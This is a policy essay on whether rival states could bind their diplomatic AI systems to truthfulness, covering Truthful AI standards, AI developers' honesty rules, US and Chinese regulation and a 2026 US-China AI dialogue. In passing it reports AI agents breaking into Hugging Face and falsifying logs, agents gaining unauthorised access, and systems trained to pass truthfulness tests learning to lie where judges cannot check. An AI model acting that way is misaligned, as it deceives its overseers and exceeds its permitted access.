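Governments often make threats that are vague on purpose. Evans and colleagues would score each reading of an ambiguous statement for truthfulness and weight it by how likely the listener is to understand it that way. Suppose A's system warns of "every necessary measure". B's officials are 70% likely to hear a threat to fire, which scores 0.05, and 30% likely to hear a threat to protest, which scores 0.9. The weighted score is 0.305, so the warning just passes the threshold of 0.3. A skilled ministry could learn to write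 threats that frighten its rival and still pass.

### The refusal

A's system may decline to say where the submarines are if it always declines. Evans and colleagues call this glomarisation. The system must also say that it won't answer rather than that it doesn't know, because "I don't know" would be a false claim about itself. Evaluators could usually judge such a claim only from indirect evidence.

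Refusals conflict with truthfulness amplification, one of the best ideas in *Truthful AI*. A user who suspects that true statements have misled him can ask about the conversation itself. B could ask A's system whether an independent auditor would judge that it had misled B in the last three minutes. If the auditor had a public record of such judgments, a false answer would be clearly negligent. Evans and colleagues hope that refusing to answer would look suspicious enough that most systems would answer. But a state has respectable reasons to refuse, such as protecting secrets, and a ministry whose system declined every follow-up question would also disable the check. The standards would have to limit refusals to certain subjects for amplification to work on the rest.

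Evans and colleagues also suggest discouraging some questions, much as employers are not supposed to pry into their staff's private lives, and perhaps making some illegal to ask. If neither government could ask about submarines, neither system would need to refuse to answer, and B could not infer anything from how A's system refused.

The published standards would also allow a few licensed lies. For example, undercover police might use an untruthful system with a court's permission. A system that may sometimes lie would still have to be truthful about when it may lie. This works badly in diplomacy, because the court that licensed state A's lie would be A's own. And if A's system admitted that it was free to lie about deployments, state B would ignore everything it said about them, even what was true. A's system could keep the same secrets by refusing to answer, without giving B a reason to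 ignore its true answers.

### Who would judge the statements

Evans and colleagues distinguish certification, which happens before a system is in use, from adjudication, which happens afterwards. Each needs something that a government would be reluctant to give. Certifiers need thorough access to the system and a guarantee that the government will deploy the one they examined. Adjudicators need a record of each disputed statement and its context, local evidence about the facts, and the power to punish. The advantage of adjudication is that it shows how the system behaves in real conversations, which certifiers can only imitate.

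A developer might eventually build a system that even its own principal could not induce to lie. States would have the most reason to certify this property, because the principal is the most likely source of the lie. Evans and colleagues doubt that any system could avoid negligent falsehoods under every possible input, so they propose weaker guarantees, such as that a system never lies to cover up an earlier mistake. Inspectors could test this by starting with a wrong answer about the missiles, pressing the system with contrary evidence, and seeing whether it corrected itself. In a crisis, this guarantee might matter more than a low error rate, since B could recover from an error that A's system would correct.

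Adjudicators could start with a cheap automatic check and fully investigate only uncertain cases. Evans and colleagues would mark many judgments as provisional and, where feasible, reverse the penalty if a condemned statement turned out to be true. They would like adjudicators to give detailed reasons for at least some decisions and publish as much of the evidence as possible, but a missile inventory could rarely be published. They also imagine watchdogs that try to trick deployed systems into saying false things. Rival states would hardly need these, because B's diplomats would be trying to do the same every day.

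Evans and colleagues worry most that somebody will capture the institution that decides what is true. A government might appoint sympathetic judges, whose early rulings would become precedents, or training material for the AI systems that judge later cases. Their warning sign is a rule that forbids an AI system from expressing some opinion, even with careful qualifications. They would base rulings on evidence rather than precedent. They also lean towards having several bodies, at least at first, so that no single actor could control them all, though they admit this makes it more likely that someone captures one of them.

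Capture of the body that judges truthfulness is almost certain between two rival states. If each state ran its own body, that body would clear its own government. A joint panel with equal numbers from both sides could deadlock over every serious case, and if it had a neutral chairman, both states would direct all their pressure at that person. The losing government could also attack the panel's reputation, as Evans and colleagues expect opponents of truthfulness standards to do. Letting the panel rule only on narrow matters of fact could give states less to gain from capturing it.

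### Whether false statements are the right target

A rule against false statements may change how an AI system deceives without reducing how much it deceives. A system that cannot exaggerate the strength of state A's army can still mislead state B with selected facts. B may then be worse off, because it trusts the system more and the remaining deceptions are harder to notice. A system trained to pass a truthfulness test would also learn what the judges are likely to believe, which isn't quite the same as what is true. In diplomacy, the judges know least about what satellites cannot detect, so the training would teach the system to lie about those things.

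The choice to send a particular message can also inform or mislead. If A's system has opened every conversation for a year by confirming that A's fleet is in port, and one morning it comments on the weather instead, B will draw a conclusion from the change, whether or not the comment is true. Checking each sentence for truth would miss this.

These are good reasons not to assume that a system that never states a falsehood never deceives, but they are weaker reasons to ban all misleading conduct between states. Under such a ban, B could accuse A of misleading emphasis after almost any conversation. Foreign ministries are also better placed than ordinary users to notice what a carefully worded statement leaves out, since they employ people to do it. A narrow ban, with a duty to answer follow-up questions on the subjects it covers, would miss some deception, but adjudicators could decide whether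 a state had violated it.

### What AI developers require

A ministry would probably build its system on a commercial model, which might already be trained to follow a company's honesty rules. Anthropic publishes such rules for its Claude models. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says Claude should "basically never directly lie or actively deceive anyone it's interacting with". The rule covers white lies and also applies to people Claude doesn't work for. When Claude negotiates on someone's behalf, perhaps with another AI agent, it should be honest with the other party without representing that party's interests. A state AI system dealing with a rival state would be in nearly the same position.

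Claude must sincerely assert only what it believes, which is a rule of honesty, not truthfulness, as Evans and colleagues use the terms. A Claude model that knew A had 40 missiles could not claim it had 60, even if the ministry told it to. If the ministry had altered its files and the model believed them, the model could claim 60 without breaking the rule. Similarly, the threat breaks the rule if the model knows what the cabinet decided, but does not necessarily break it if the cabinet has told the model nothing.

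The constitution is stricter about misleading statements than Evans and colleagues are. It rules out deception through technically true statements, selective emphasis and misleading implication. Claude may openly decline to share information, so the refusal about the submarines is acceptable. But the constitution treats deliberately vague answers, given to avoid controversy or to placate people, as a breach of honesty, and diplomats routinely give such answers. "Every necessary measure" might pass the scoring system and still violate the constitution.

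However, a ministry could still use Claude to deceive, because the honesty rules cover only Claude's own assertions. Whether Claude should help somebody else deceive is a question for its rules about harm, so an official might be able to have it draft a bluff and then send the bluff himself. The honesty rules also exempt performative statements, which both speakers know are not the speaker's real views, as in role-play. A ministry would have a poor case for exempting bluffs on the grounds that everyone knows diplomats bluff, since a bluff works only if the other side may take it seriously. A model that mistook a real crisis for a wargame would be a bigger problem, because it might regard its lies as part of the game and do a lot of damage. Models increasingly recognise tests, but they could also mistake a real situation for one.

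OpenAI's honesty rules are easier to override. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for how its models behave, both in ChatGPT and in the interface through which other developers use them. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) lists honesty among the framework's default behaviours. OpenAI's instructions take priority over developers' instructions, which take priority over users'. OpenAI says that most of the Model Spec consists of guidelines that developers and users can override within fixed limits. In the February 2025 version, they could override the honesty rule, and a user could explicitly ask the assistant to lie.

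That version mainly protected the user from being misled. A ministry that built its own system would be the developer and possibly the user, while B would be an outsider. The ministry could tell the system to claim 60 missiles, and only another rule, such as one against causing serious harm, might prevent that. OpenAI has promised not to use system messages, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, to compromise objectivity in its own products such as ChatGPT. That promise does not restrict a ministry that writes its own system messages.

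Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's rules clearly cover the systems that governments would use for this work. Askell and colleagues wrote Anthropic's constitution for its mainline, general-access models, and note that some models for specialised uses do not fully fit it, without naming them. In 2025, Anthropic announced Claude Gov models for American national security agencies, and OpenAI offered the US government custom national security models on a limited basis. Neither company appears to have published separate honesty rules for these models or explicitly exempted them from existing ones, so a rival state could not safely assume that they are bound by honesty rules or that they are exempt.

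Even where the rules apply, they describe a company's intentions for its product. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that training is imperfect, that Claude may not always behave as the constitution describes, and that the document will probably change in important ways. B would have no right to object to those changes.

### American and Chinese rules

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that required federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. To meet the first, a model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Agencies were to write the principles into their contracts and make any supplier that broke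 them pay for removing its model. The White House budget office issued guidance for agencies in December 2025.

The order also directed the budget office to make exceptions, where appropriate, for national security systems. American law defines these broadly, to include systems for intelligence work, systems for commanding forces, and systems that hold information classified in the interest of defence or foreign policy. An AI system that held the missile count, the cabinet's decision and the submarines' positions would almost certainly qualify.

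Removing the exception would not be enough to protect a foreign government. A question that B's diplomats typed into an American system might literally count as a user's factual question. But the duty is in a contract between the supplier and the agency, so only the agency that had ordered the false answer could complain about it. The supplier could fairly reply that it had delivered a truthful model and the customer had told the model to lie. To protect B, the order would have to bind the agency as well as the supplier, and give B some way to enforce it.

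China's main rules are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023. An earlier draft required AI-generated content to be true and accurate. The final text calls for providers to take effective measures, based on the type of service, to improve accuracy and reliability. The same article requires them to uphold core socialist values and prohibits content that endangers national security or harms the country's image. Both prohibitions could arguably cover a truthful admission that the navy was short of ammunition.

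The measures apply to services for the public in mainland China. They do not cover organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public, so a foreign ministry's system for talking to other governments would fall outside them. An accompanying technical standard from 2024 requires providers to keep one bank of questions that a model should refuse and another that it should answer. In tests, the model must refuse at least 95% of the first and at most 5% of the second. Two rival states could borrow this method, but they would need to agree on a list of subjects the models should refuse to discuss, and the Chinese list serves the Chinese state.

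The Chinese rules would protect B only if they covered systems that address foreigners and put accuracy ahead of the country's image when the two conflicted. The table applies each set of rules to A's three statements.

| Rules | False count of 60 missiles | Empty threat to fire | Refusal about submarines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligent-falsehood standard | Breach by the system, or by the ministry if it altered the files | Breach only if B's ships pass and A's navy holds fire | Allowed if consistent |
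| Anthropic's constitution | Breach if the system knows the true count | Breach if the system knows the cabinet's decision | Allowed |
| OpenAI's Model Spec, 2025 version | Against a default that the ministry may override | Against a default that the ministry may override | Allowed |
| US procurement order | Probably exempt as a national security system | Probably exempt | Probably exempt |
| Chinese interim measures | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

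### What two rivals could judge together

If both governments extended their own rules to cover what their systems told each other, they would disagree about which statements were true. The American order treats diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that distorts accuracy, and the Chinese measures require socialist values. Asked who owns the strait, each state's system could give its own government's answer, pass certification at home, and contradict the other. An agreement that covered every statement would therefore put both states in breach from the first day, at least in the other's view.

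Evans and colleagues offer a way to narrow the standard to "straightforwardly settled" questions, which the vast majority of people who investigate them thoroughly do not find controversial. Two rival states could require that this be true of investigators in both countries. Evans and colleagues also suggest standards of different strictness, with the most trust given to systems that largely avoid controversial statements. State systems could follow the strictest standard when they talk to each other and leave the question of who owns the strait to the ambassadors.

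Judges need both an agreed meaning for each statement and evidence that both sides can examine. Statements about the number and position of large objects at a stated time meet both needs well once the states have defined their terms, such as whether a missile without a warhead counts. Disputes can still arise, as when Russia and the United States could not agree whether one missile flew more than 500 kilometres. Both sides' instruments can often show whether and when a ship fired. What one system told the other is even easier to verify if both messages carry digital signatures.

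Orders and cabinet decisions are harder to check. Both states understand what it means for a cabinet to authorise its navy to fire, but only one of them has the minutes. A's government could give B a digital fingerprint of the minutes of each decision on the day it was made, then show the minutes to a panel after the crisis. The fingerprint would prove that nobody had rewritten those minutes since, but not that the ministers had meant what they wrote or that no other minutes existed.

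The standard should exclude some statements because no joint panel will settle whether they are true, such as claims about who started the dispute, whether a naval exercise is defensive, or whether a blockade is lawful. A panel also could not rule on what a cabinet would do in circumstances the cabinet has not yet discussed, though this is often what the rival most wants to know.

The facts that two states could judge most easily tend to be the ones satellites already show them. A narrow standard would add most on things that can be counted but are hidden, such as ammunition stocks, trained crews, or pilots' flying hours. Russia badly misjudged Japan on matters of this kind in 1904. An inspector could later check such numbers against stores and records, and the two sides could agree on the totals without sharing a political philosophy. But governments guard these numbers closely, as Britain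 guarded its military shortages in the 1930s, so many of them would probably end up on the list of subjects on which the systems could stay silent.

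## How an agreement might be negotiated

In late September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI and to open a channel for reporting serious AI incidents to each other. Neither government has publicly promised that its reports will be true, or said that an AI system will send them. But the channel is probably the closest thing two rivals have to a forum for making such a promise.

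### What Washington and Beijing agreed

The agreement came out of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, and each government published its own version. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews article, reproduces the key passages of both.

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
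| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

Small differences between the American and Chinese accounts show how easily two governments can disagree about a plain fact. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). China's text does not use the term. Its foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa reported in *КМГ*. If an American state AI system told a Chinese one that both leaders had adopted the term, the two governments might sincerely disagree about whether that was true.

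Accounts also differ on whether the talks had already begun. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* cites China's commerce ministry as saying that Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had held the first session. The White House's reference to a "next" exchange fits this account. But Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*, citing the US administration, described the November talks as the first.

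The Taiwanese news site UDN, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, reported that the two sides had confirmed 27 November for the next session. This is a single report, and it is unconfirmed whether the session took place that day or produced anything.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. China promised greater cooperation on AI in its account of the meeting, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The next day, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what they would be or when they would apply.

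Bessent was more specific about the meeting, saying the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him referring first to "any military decisions" and then to "major" actions, a much narrower promise. The understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government has publicly explained how it would work or be monitored. The two sides would have to settle which decisions the promise covers before anyone could judge whether a statement about compliance was true.

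The United States and China have published almost nothing about what information each will share. The White House did not define "incident", and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) found it unclear what notifications each side would give. On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). A week later, public statements still left out who would staff the channel and what would follow an alert (*U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, EconoTimes, 2026).

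### Incident reports as a first subject

Specialists told VOA what the channel might be used for. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought one likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shut down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents and unexpected behaviour during research from deliberate attacks that use AI.

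Truthful reports would be most useful for telling accidents from attacks. Suppose one of state A's AI agents breaks into the computers that run state B's port on the strait. A's system reports that it was an accident, but a government that had ordered the intrusion would also want to call it an accident.

Suppose also that B thinks 80% of such intrusions are accidents, and will hold back from retaliating only if it is at least 90% sure that an intrusion was an accident. (These numbers are invented.) If A would claim an accident in every case, B learns nothing from the claim. B stays at 80% and retaliates, usually against a government that meant no harm. Now suppose an agreement leads A to refuse to answer in three-quarters of the cases where it ordered the intrusion. A claim of accident then raises B's confidence to about 94%, and B holds back. Acemoglu and Wolitzky describe this problem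 of misperception, and both states gain from solving it.

Incident reports have other advantages as a first subject. They mostly concern past events, and the victim has its own evidence, in this case the records on the port's computers. They might also be frequent, which makes cheating less attractive. In the worked model, a lie was worth 15 times what the agreement was worth per dispute, so lying was hard to deter when disputes were rare. If the same ratio applied to monthly incident reports, a government certain of being caught would keep its word even if it valued next year only half as much as this one.

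However, the government may not know the truth itself. VOA cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. A ministry that relied on such logs could unknowingly send its rival a false report. The agreement should therefore treat early reports as provisional and include a duty to correct them, like the one in the 1936 radio convention. Triolo adds that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. Without them, companies might not tell a ministry about an incident, and the ministry's AI system could truthfully say it knew of none.

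A promise not to lie does not oblige either state to report incidents. The agreement would also need a threshold above which each state must notify the other, a deadline for doing so, and a right to ask about incidents the other has not reported.

Reports could also reveal what a country's most advanced models can do and where its security is weak. Triolo expects the channel's durability to depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. They could limit each report to when the incident began, which foreign systems it affected, whether it has stopped and whether anyone authorised it, leaving out the method of entry. B would still learn what it most needs to know about the port, though its engineers would want to know how the agent got in so they could repair the damage.

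### One channel or every statement

Negotiators would have to decide whether the promise covers everything a state's AI systems tell the rival or only what they send through one marked channel. An honesty policy that the research organisation Forethought drafted for companies that deal with AI systems shows why a narrower promise can be easier to believe. A company has to test its models with invented scenarios, so it could hardly keep a promise never to deceive them. If the promise has a defined scope, the company can keep testing and still be believed when it needs to be.

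A foreign ministry has a problem similar to that of a company dealing with its own AI model. It might accept one channel in which it must tell the truth, though it won't give up all the ambiguity of ordinary diplomacy. The comparison is limited because a company controls most of the information its model receives, while a rival state can use satellites and spies to check what it is told.

A marked channel would also produce fewer false accusations. At the Bird Labs probe's false-alarm rate, a truthful state that made only three marked statements in a crisis would have a 94% chance of avoiding a false alarm. In the worked model, that is just high enough for the agreement to deter lies, provided the rival catches every lie and treats each alarm as an accusation.

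However, B could ask A to repeat on the marked channel any interesting remark it had made elsewhere, and treat a refusal as an admission that the remark was false. This would erode the right to stay silent. The states could reduce this problem by listing the subjects the channel covers and agreeing not to use it to ask about anything else. A channel for incident reports would need only a short list.

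### Facts, orders and intentions

A promise to be truthful only about facts would be easier to judge than one that also covered intentions, but it would leave out much of what makes bluffing dangerous. For example, an agreement that covered only past incidents would not prohibit a false threat to fire on ships that pass a certain lighthouse.

Orders that a government has already given offer some middle ground. Whether anyone authorised the port intrusion is a question about a past decision, even though the answer reveals what the government intended. The Shenzhen understanding suggests a similar question, whether a human approved a particular military operation. The answers would still be hard to check, but they would be true or false when given, unlike a forecast of what a cabinet will do next month.

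Negotiators could begin with what AI systems say about incidents and orders, and add threats only after they find a way to examine cabinet records. The early agreement would mainly prevent accidental conflicts, a smaller aim than preventing wars that begin with a bluff.

### Joining together or in stages

If one state joined first, it would lose 2.25 per dispute in the worked model while it alone was truthful. A state that went first for four disputes would lose 9 and need five disputes of mutual truthfulness to recover it. This might be tolerable if the other state were certain to follow, but that state gets 52.25 per dispute while it waits and only 50 once it joins. It therefore has an incentive to keep delaying by citing technical problems with its system.

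Both states should join on the same day and add subjects to the agreement in stages. They might start by exchanging reports on old incidents that both have already investigated, which would let them test the signatures, translations and definitions when neither would gain much by lying. Reports on current incidents would follow, and perhaps later reports on numbers of ships or missiles.

Progress at one stage would be weak evidence of progress at the next. A government might report incidents truthfully for years because those reports do it little harm, and then lie about its missiles. Evans and colleagues warn about people who build trust with small truths, and the same warning applies to governments, so each new subject would need its own checks.

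### When one side suspects a lie

A state accused of making a false statement could have a day or two to correct it or produce records that support it, so that a single mistake would not end the agreement. A statement corrected promptly would be treated as an error, but refusing to correct a proven falsehood would suspend the exchange of reports. The minimum suspension in the worked model is 15 disputes, or 15 months if reports are monthly, which two governments could carry out.

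The accuser may be unwilling to reveal how it knows a statement is false, as Britain and the United States were with Pasechnik's evidence. To get round this, the agreement could let each state challenge a fixed number of statements every year without giving reasons. A state could mix challenges based on secret intelligence with challenges to statements it already believed, which would make it harder for the accused state to work out which of its officials was talking to the other side.

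The United States and China would still need a way to handle disputes, and neither government's public position makes that easy. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, wrote that dialogue with China "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reported. China wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, although its foreign ministry is also willing to keep talking to Washington directly, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Washington would probably reject an international tribunal. A small joint panel that established facts but had no power to punish would fit both positions better, and each state could decide for itself whether to suspend the agreement.

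### Leaving the agreement

Weapons treaties commonly require a state to give notice before it leaves. The INF Treaty required six months, which gave the other side time to prepare. A long notice period would be dangerous in a truthfulness agreement, because a state that has decided to leave no longer fears losing the agreement and so has the least to lose by lying.

Letting a state leave at once, but keeping its earlier statements open to challenge, would be safer than requiring a notice period. A's messages would lose the mark as soon as it left, so B would know not to rely on them. During a notice period, B might go on trusting a government that no longer cared about being caught. Immediate exit would still carry a risk, though, because A might leave at the start of a crisis, which would alarm B and could make the crisis worse. The states would also have to keep the signed messages and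 the files behind them for some years, or the right to challenge old statements would be worth little.

### Making the promise believable

Patell and Guest, in a 2026 analysis of credible commitment, consider tying hands, sunk costs and writing limits into a model's specification (OpenAI's Model Spec is one example of a specification). A government ties its hands when it does something now that will make breaking its word more damaging to it later, such as staking a leader's reputation on the promise. It sinks a cost when it gives up something at the start that it cannot recover, on the theory that only a sincere government would do so.

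Tying hands does not work very well for promises of truthfulness. A president who promised that the state's AI system would never lie might lose support at home if it did, but only if the public found out, and voters may not mind a lie that fooled a rival. A law would do more, because it could make it an offence for officials to give the system false files and would protect any official who refused, provided that independent courts enforced it.

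Unless states can catch lies quickly, a large, nonrefundable entrance fee would deter honest governments before dishonest ones. In the worked model, a truthful member of the agreement gains 2 per dispute compared with having no agreement, while a member that secretly lies gains 8.75 per dispute for as long as its rival believes it. If the rival discovers the lying system in the first dispute, a truthful state gains more in total after five disputes, so a high enough fee could keep liars out. But suppose the rival has only a one in ten chance of discovering the system in each dispute. Ignoring discounting, the liar then expects to profit for ten disputes and gain 87.5, and a truthful state would need 44 disputes to gain as much. Spending on inspection is more useful than an equally expensive gesture because it also raises the chance of detection.

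Writing the limit into the specification suits a truthfulness agreement best, because the specification applies to the system that makes the statements. It could forbid the system from asserting anything on the marked channel that its files contradict, even if the ministry told it to. B's inspectors could test the system against that rule. The rule's reliability would depend on how well it was checked, because the ministry would still control the files and training does not always make a model follow its specification.

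All three methods are weaker when leaders change. At the Shenzhen meeting, Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things", according to the Straits Times. Trump has two years left in office. A successor does not inherit his reputation for keeping a promise, and will regard money already spent as gone. A specification lasts until the new government orders a different model. If attestation works, though, B will see that the model has changed, so the successor could still abandon the rule, but it would be harder to do secretly.

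A shift in power is harder to deal with. If A becomes much stronger, its truthful system will announce that A now wants more of the strait. Nothing in the specification would limit A's demands, and B's fear of them could cause the kind of war that Powell describes. The two states would need a separate agreement about the strait, and the shift in power would make that hard to enforce too.

### The charge that only one side would comply

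Dodge and Hochberg argued in July 2026 that Beijing would cheat while American law held the United States to the agreement. An American company that built a system for the government would have lawyers, shareholders, and employees who might talk to Congress or the press. A Chinese ministry that ordered a false statement would face no independent court and far less risk of exposure by journalists. The same promise could therefore bind the United States much more tightly than China.

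In the worked model, if the United States were truthful and believed a rival that secretly lied, it would do worse than with no agreement. It would get 43.25 per dispute, compared with 48 if neither state were truthful. The Soviet biological weapons programme is a precedent for such cheating, since it grew under a treaty that the United States was observing.

The best reply is that Washington would not have to believe a statement just because Beijing had signed an agreement. It could rely only on claims it had some way to check. In the worked model, a state that is truthful while its rival is not, but is not fooled, gets 45.75, so ignoring unchecked claims would avoid slightly more than half of the harm. The rest comes from being truthful alone. The United States could then leave, or limit the agreement to subjects on which cheating would be noticed. Incident reports are a fairly good choice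 for this reason. If a Chinese agent broke into an American hospital's computers, the hospital would have its own records, though they might not show who gave the order.

American law might also bind Washington less than Dodge and Hochberg's argument assumes. The 2025 order on truthful AI would probably not cover a system that spoke to China about military matters, so Congress would have to pass a law that did. Secrecy would then make it hard for outsiders to see whether officials were obeying it. Still, the reply does not fully answer the objection where claims are hard to check, such as those about hidden ammunition stocks or a cabinet's intentions. On such matters, an American system bound by an enforceable law could be telling the truth to a rival that was free to lie.

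Chinese commentators have worried about unequal advantage rather than unequal compliance. Cui Fan, a professor of trade in Beijing, said that the United States seemed to want to manage risks jointly with China while keeping its technological lead, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). The US Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen summit, so a Chinese official could reasonably suspect that Washington would use a truthful report about a Chinese model to justify further restrictions.

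### Who might refuse

The United States might refuse because it is ahead. VOA reported that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that America has an advantage in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A detailed report of what an American model did during an accident could help China catch up. McGuire thought the limited results of the September summit might be close to the most the relationship would allow, but he also thought talks could help both governments understand the risks.

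China might refuse because the weaker side often depends more on secrecy. Global Times called nuclear negotiations among China, Russia and the United States neither fair nor realistic at this stage, because China's arsenal is so much smaller than the other two countries'. A similar argument applies to truthful answers about weapons. Requiring them equally of both sides would still favour the larger force, because a state with few missiles has more to lose if its rival learns how many it has.

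In the worked model, a strong state that usually makes the offer could compensate a weaker one for joining and still gain overall. Bessent and He also lead the trade talks, so instead of money they could offer tariff cuts or access to chips in return for information. But one side could then threaten to stop its incident reports whenever the other raised a tariff. Negotiators could use concessions to persuade a state to join while agreeing that later trade disputes would not suspend the reports.

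Groups within each country would also resist an agreement. Intelligence agencies would worry about what the answers revealed, and military commanders might want to keep the option of deceiving an enemy. Foreign ministries would lose some control over wording, and AI companies might object to reporting embarrassing accidents if a foreign government could learn of them. An agreement limited to a few facts about incidents would threaten these groups less than one covering missiles and war plans.
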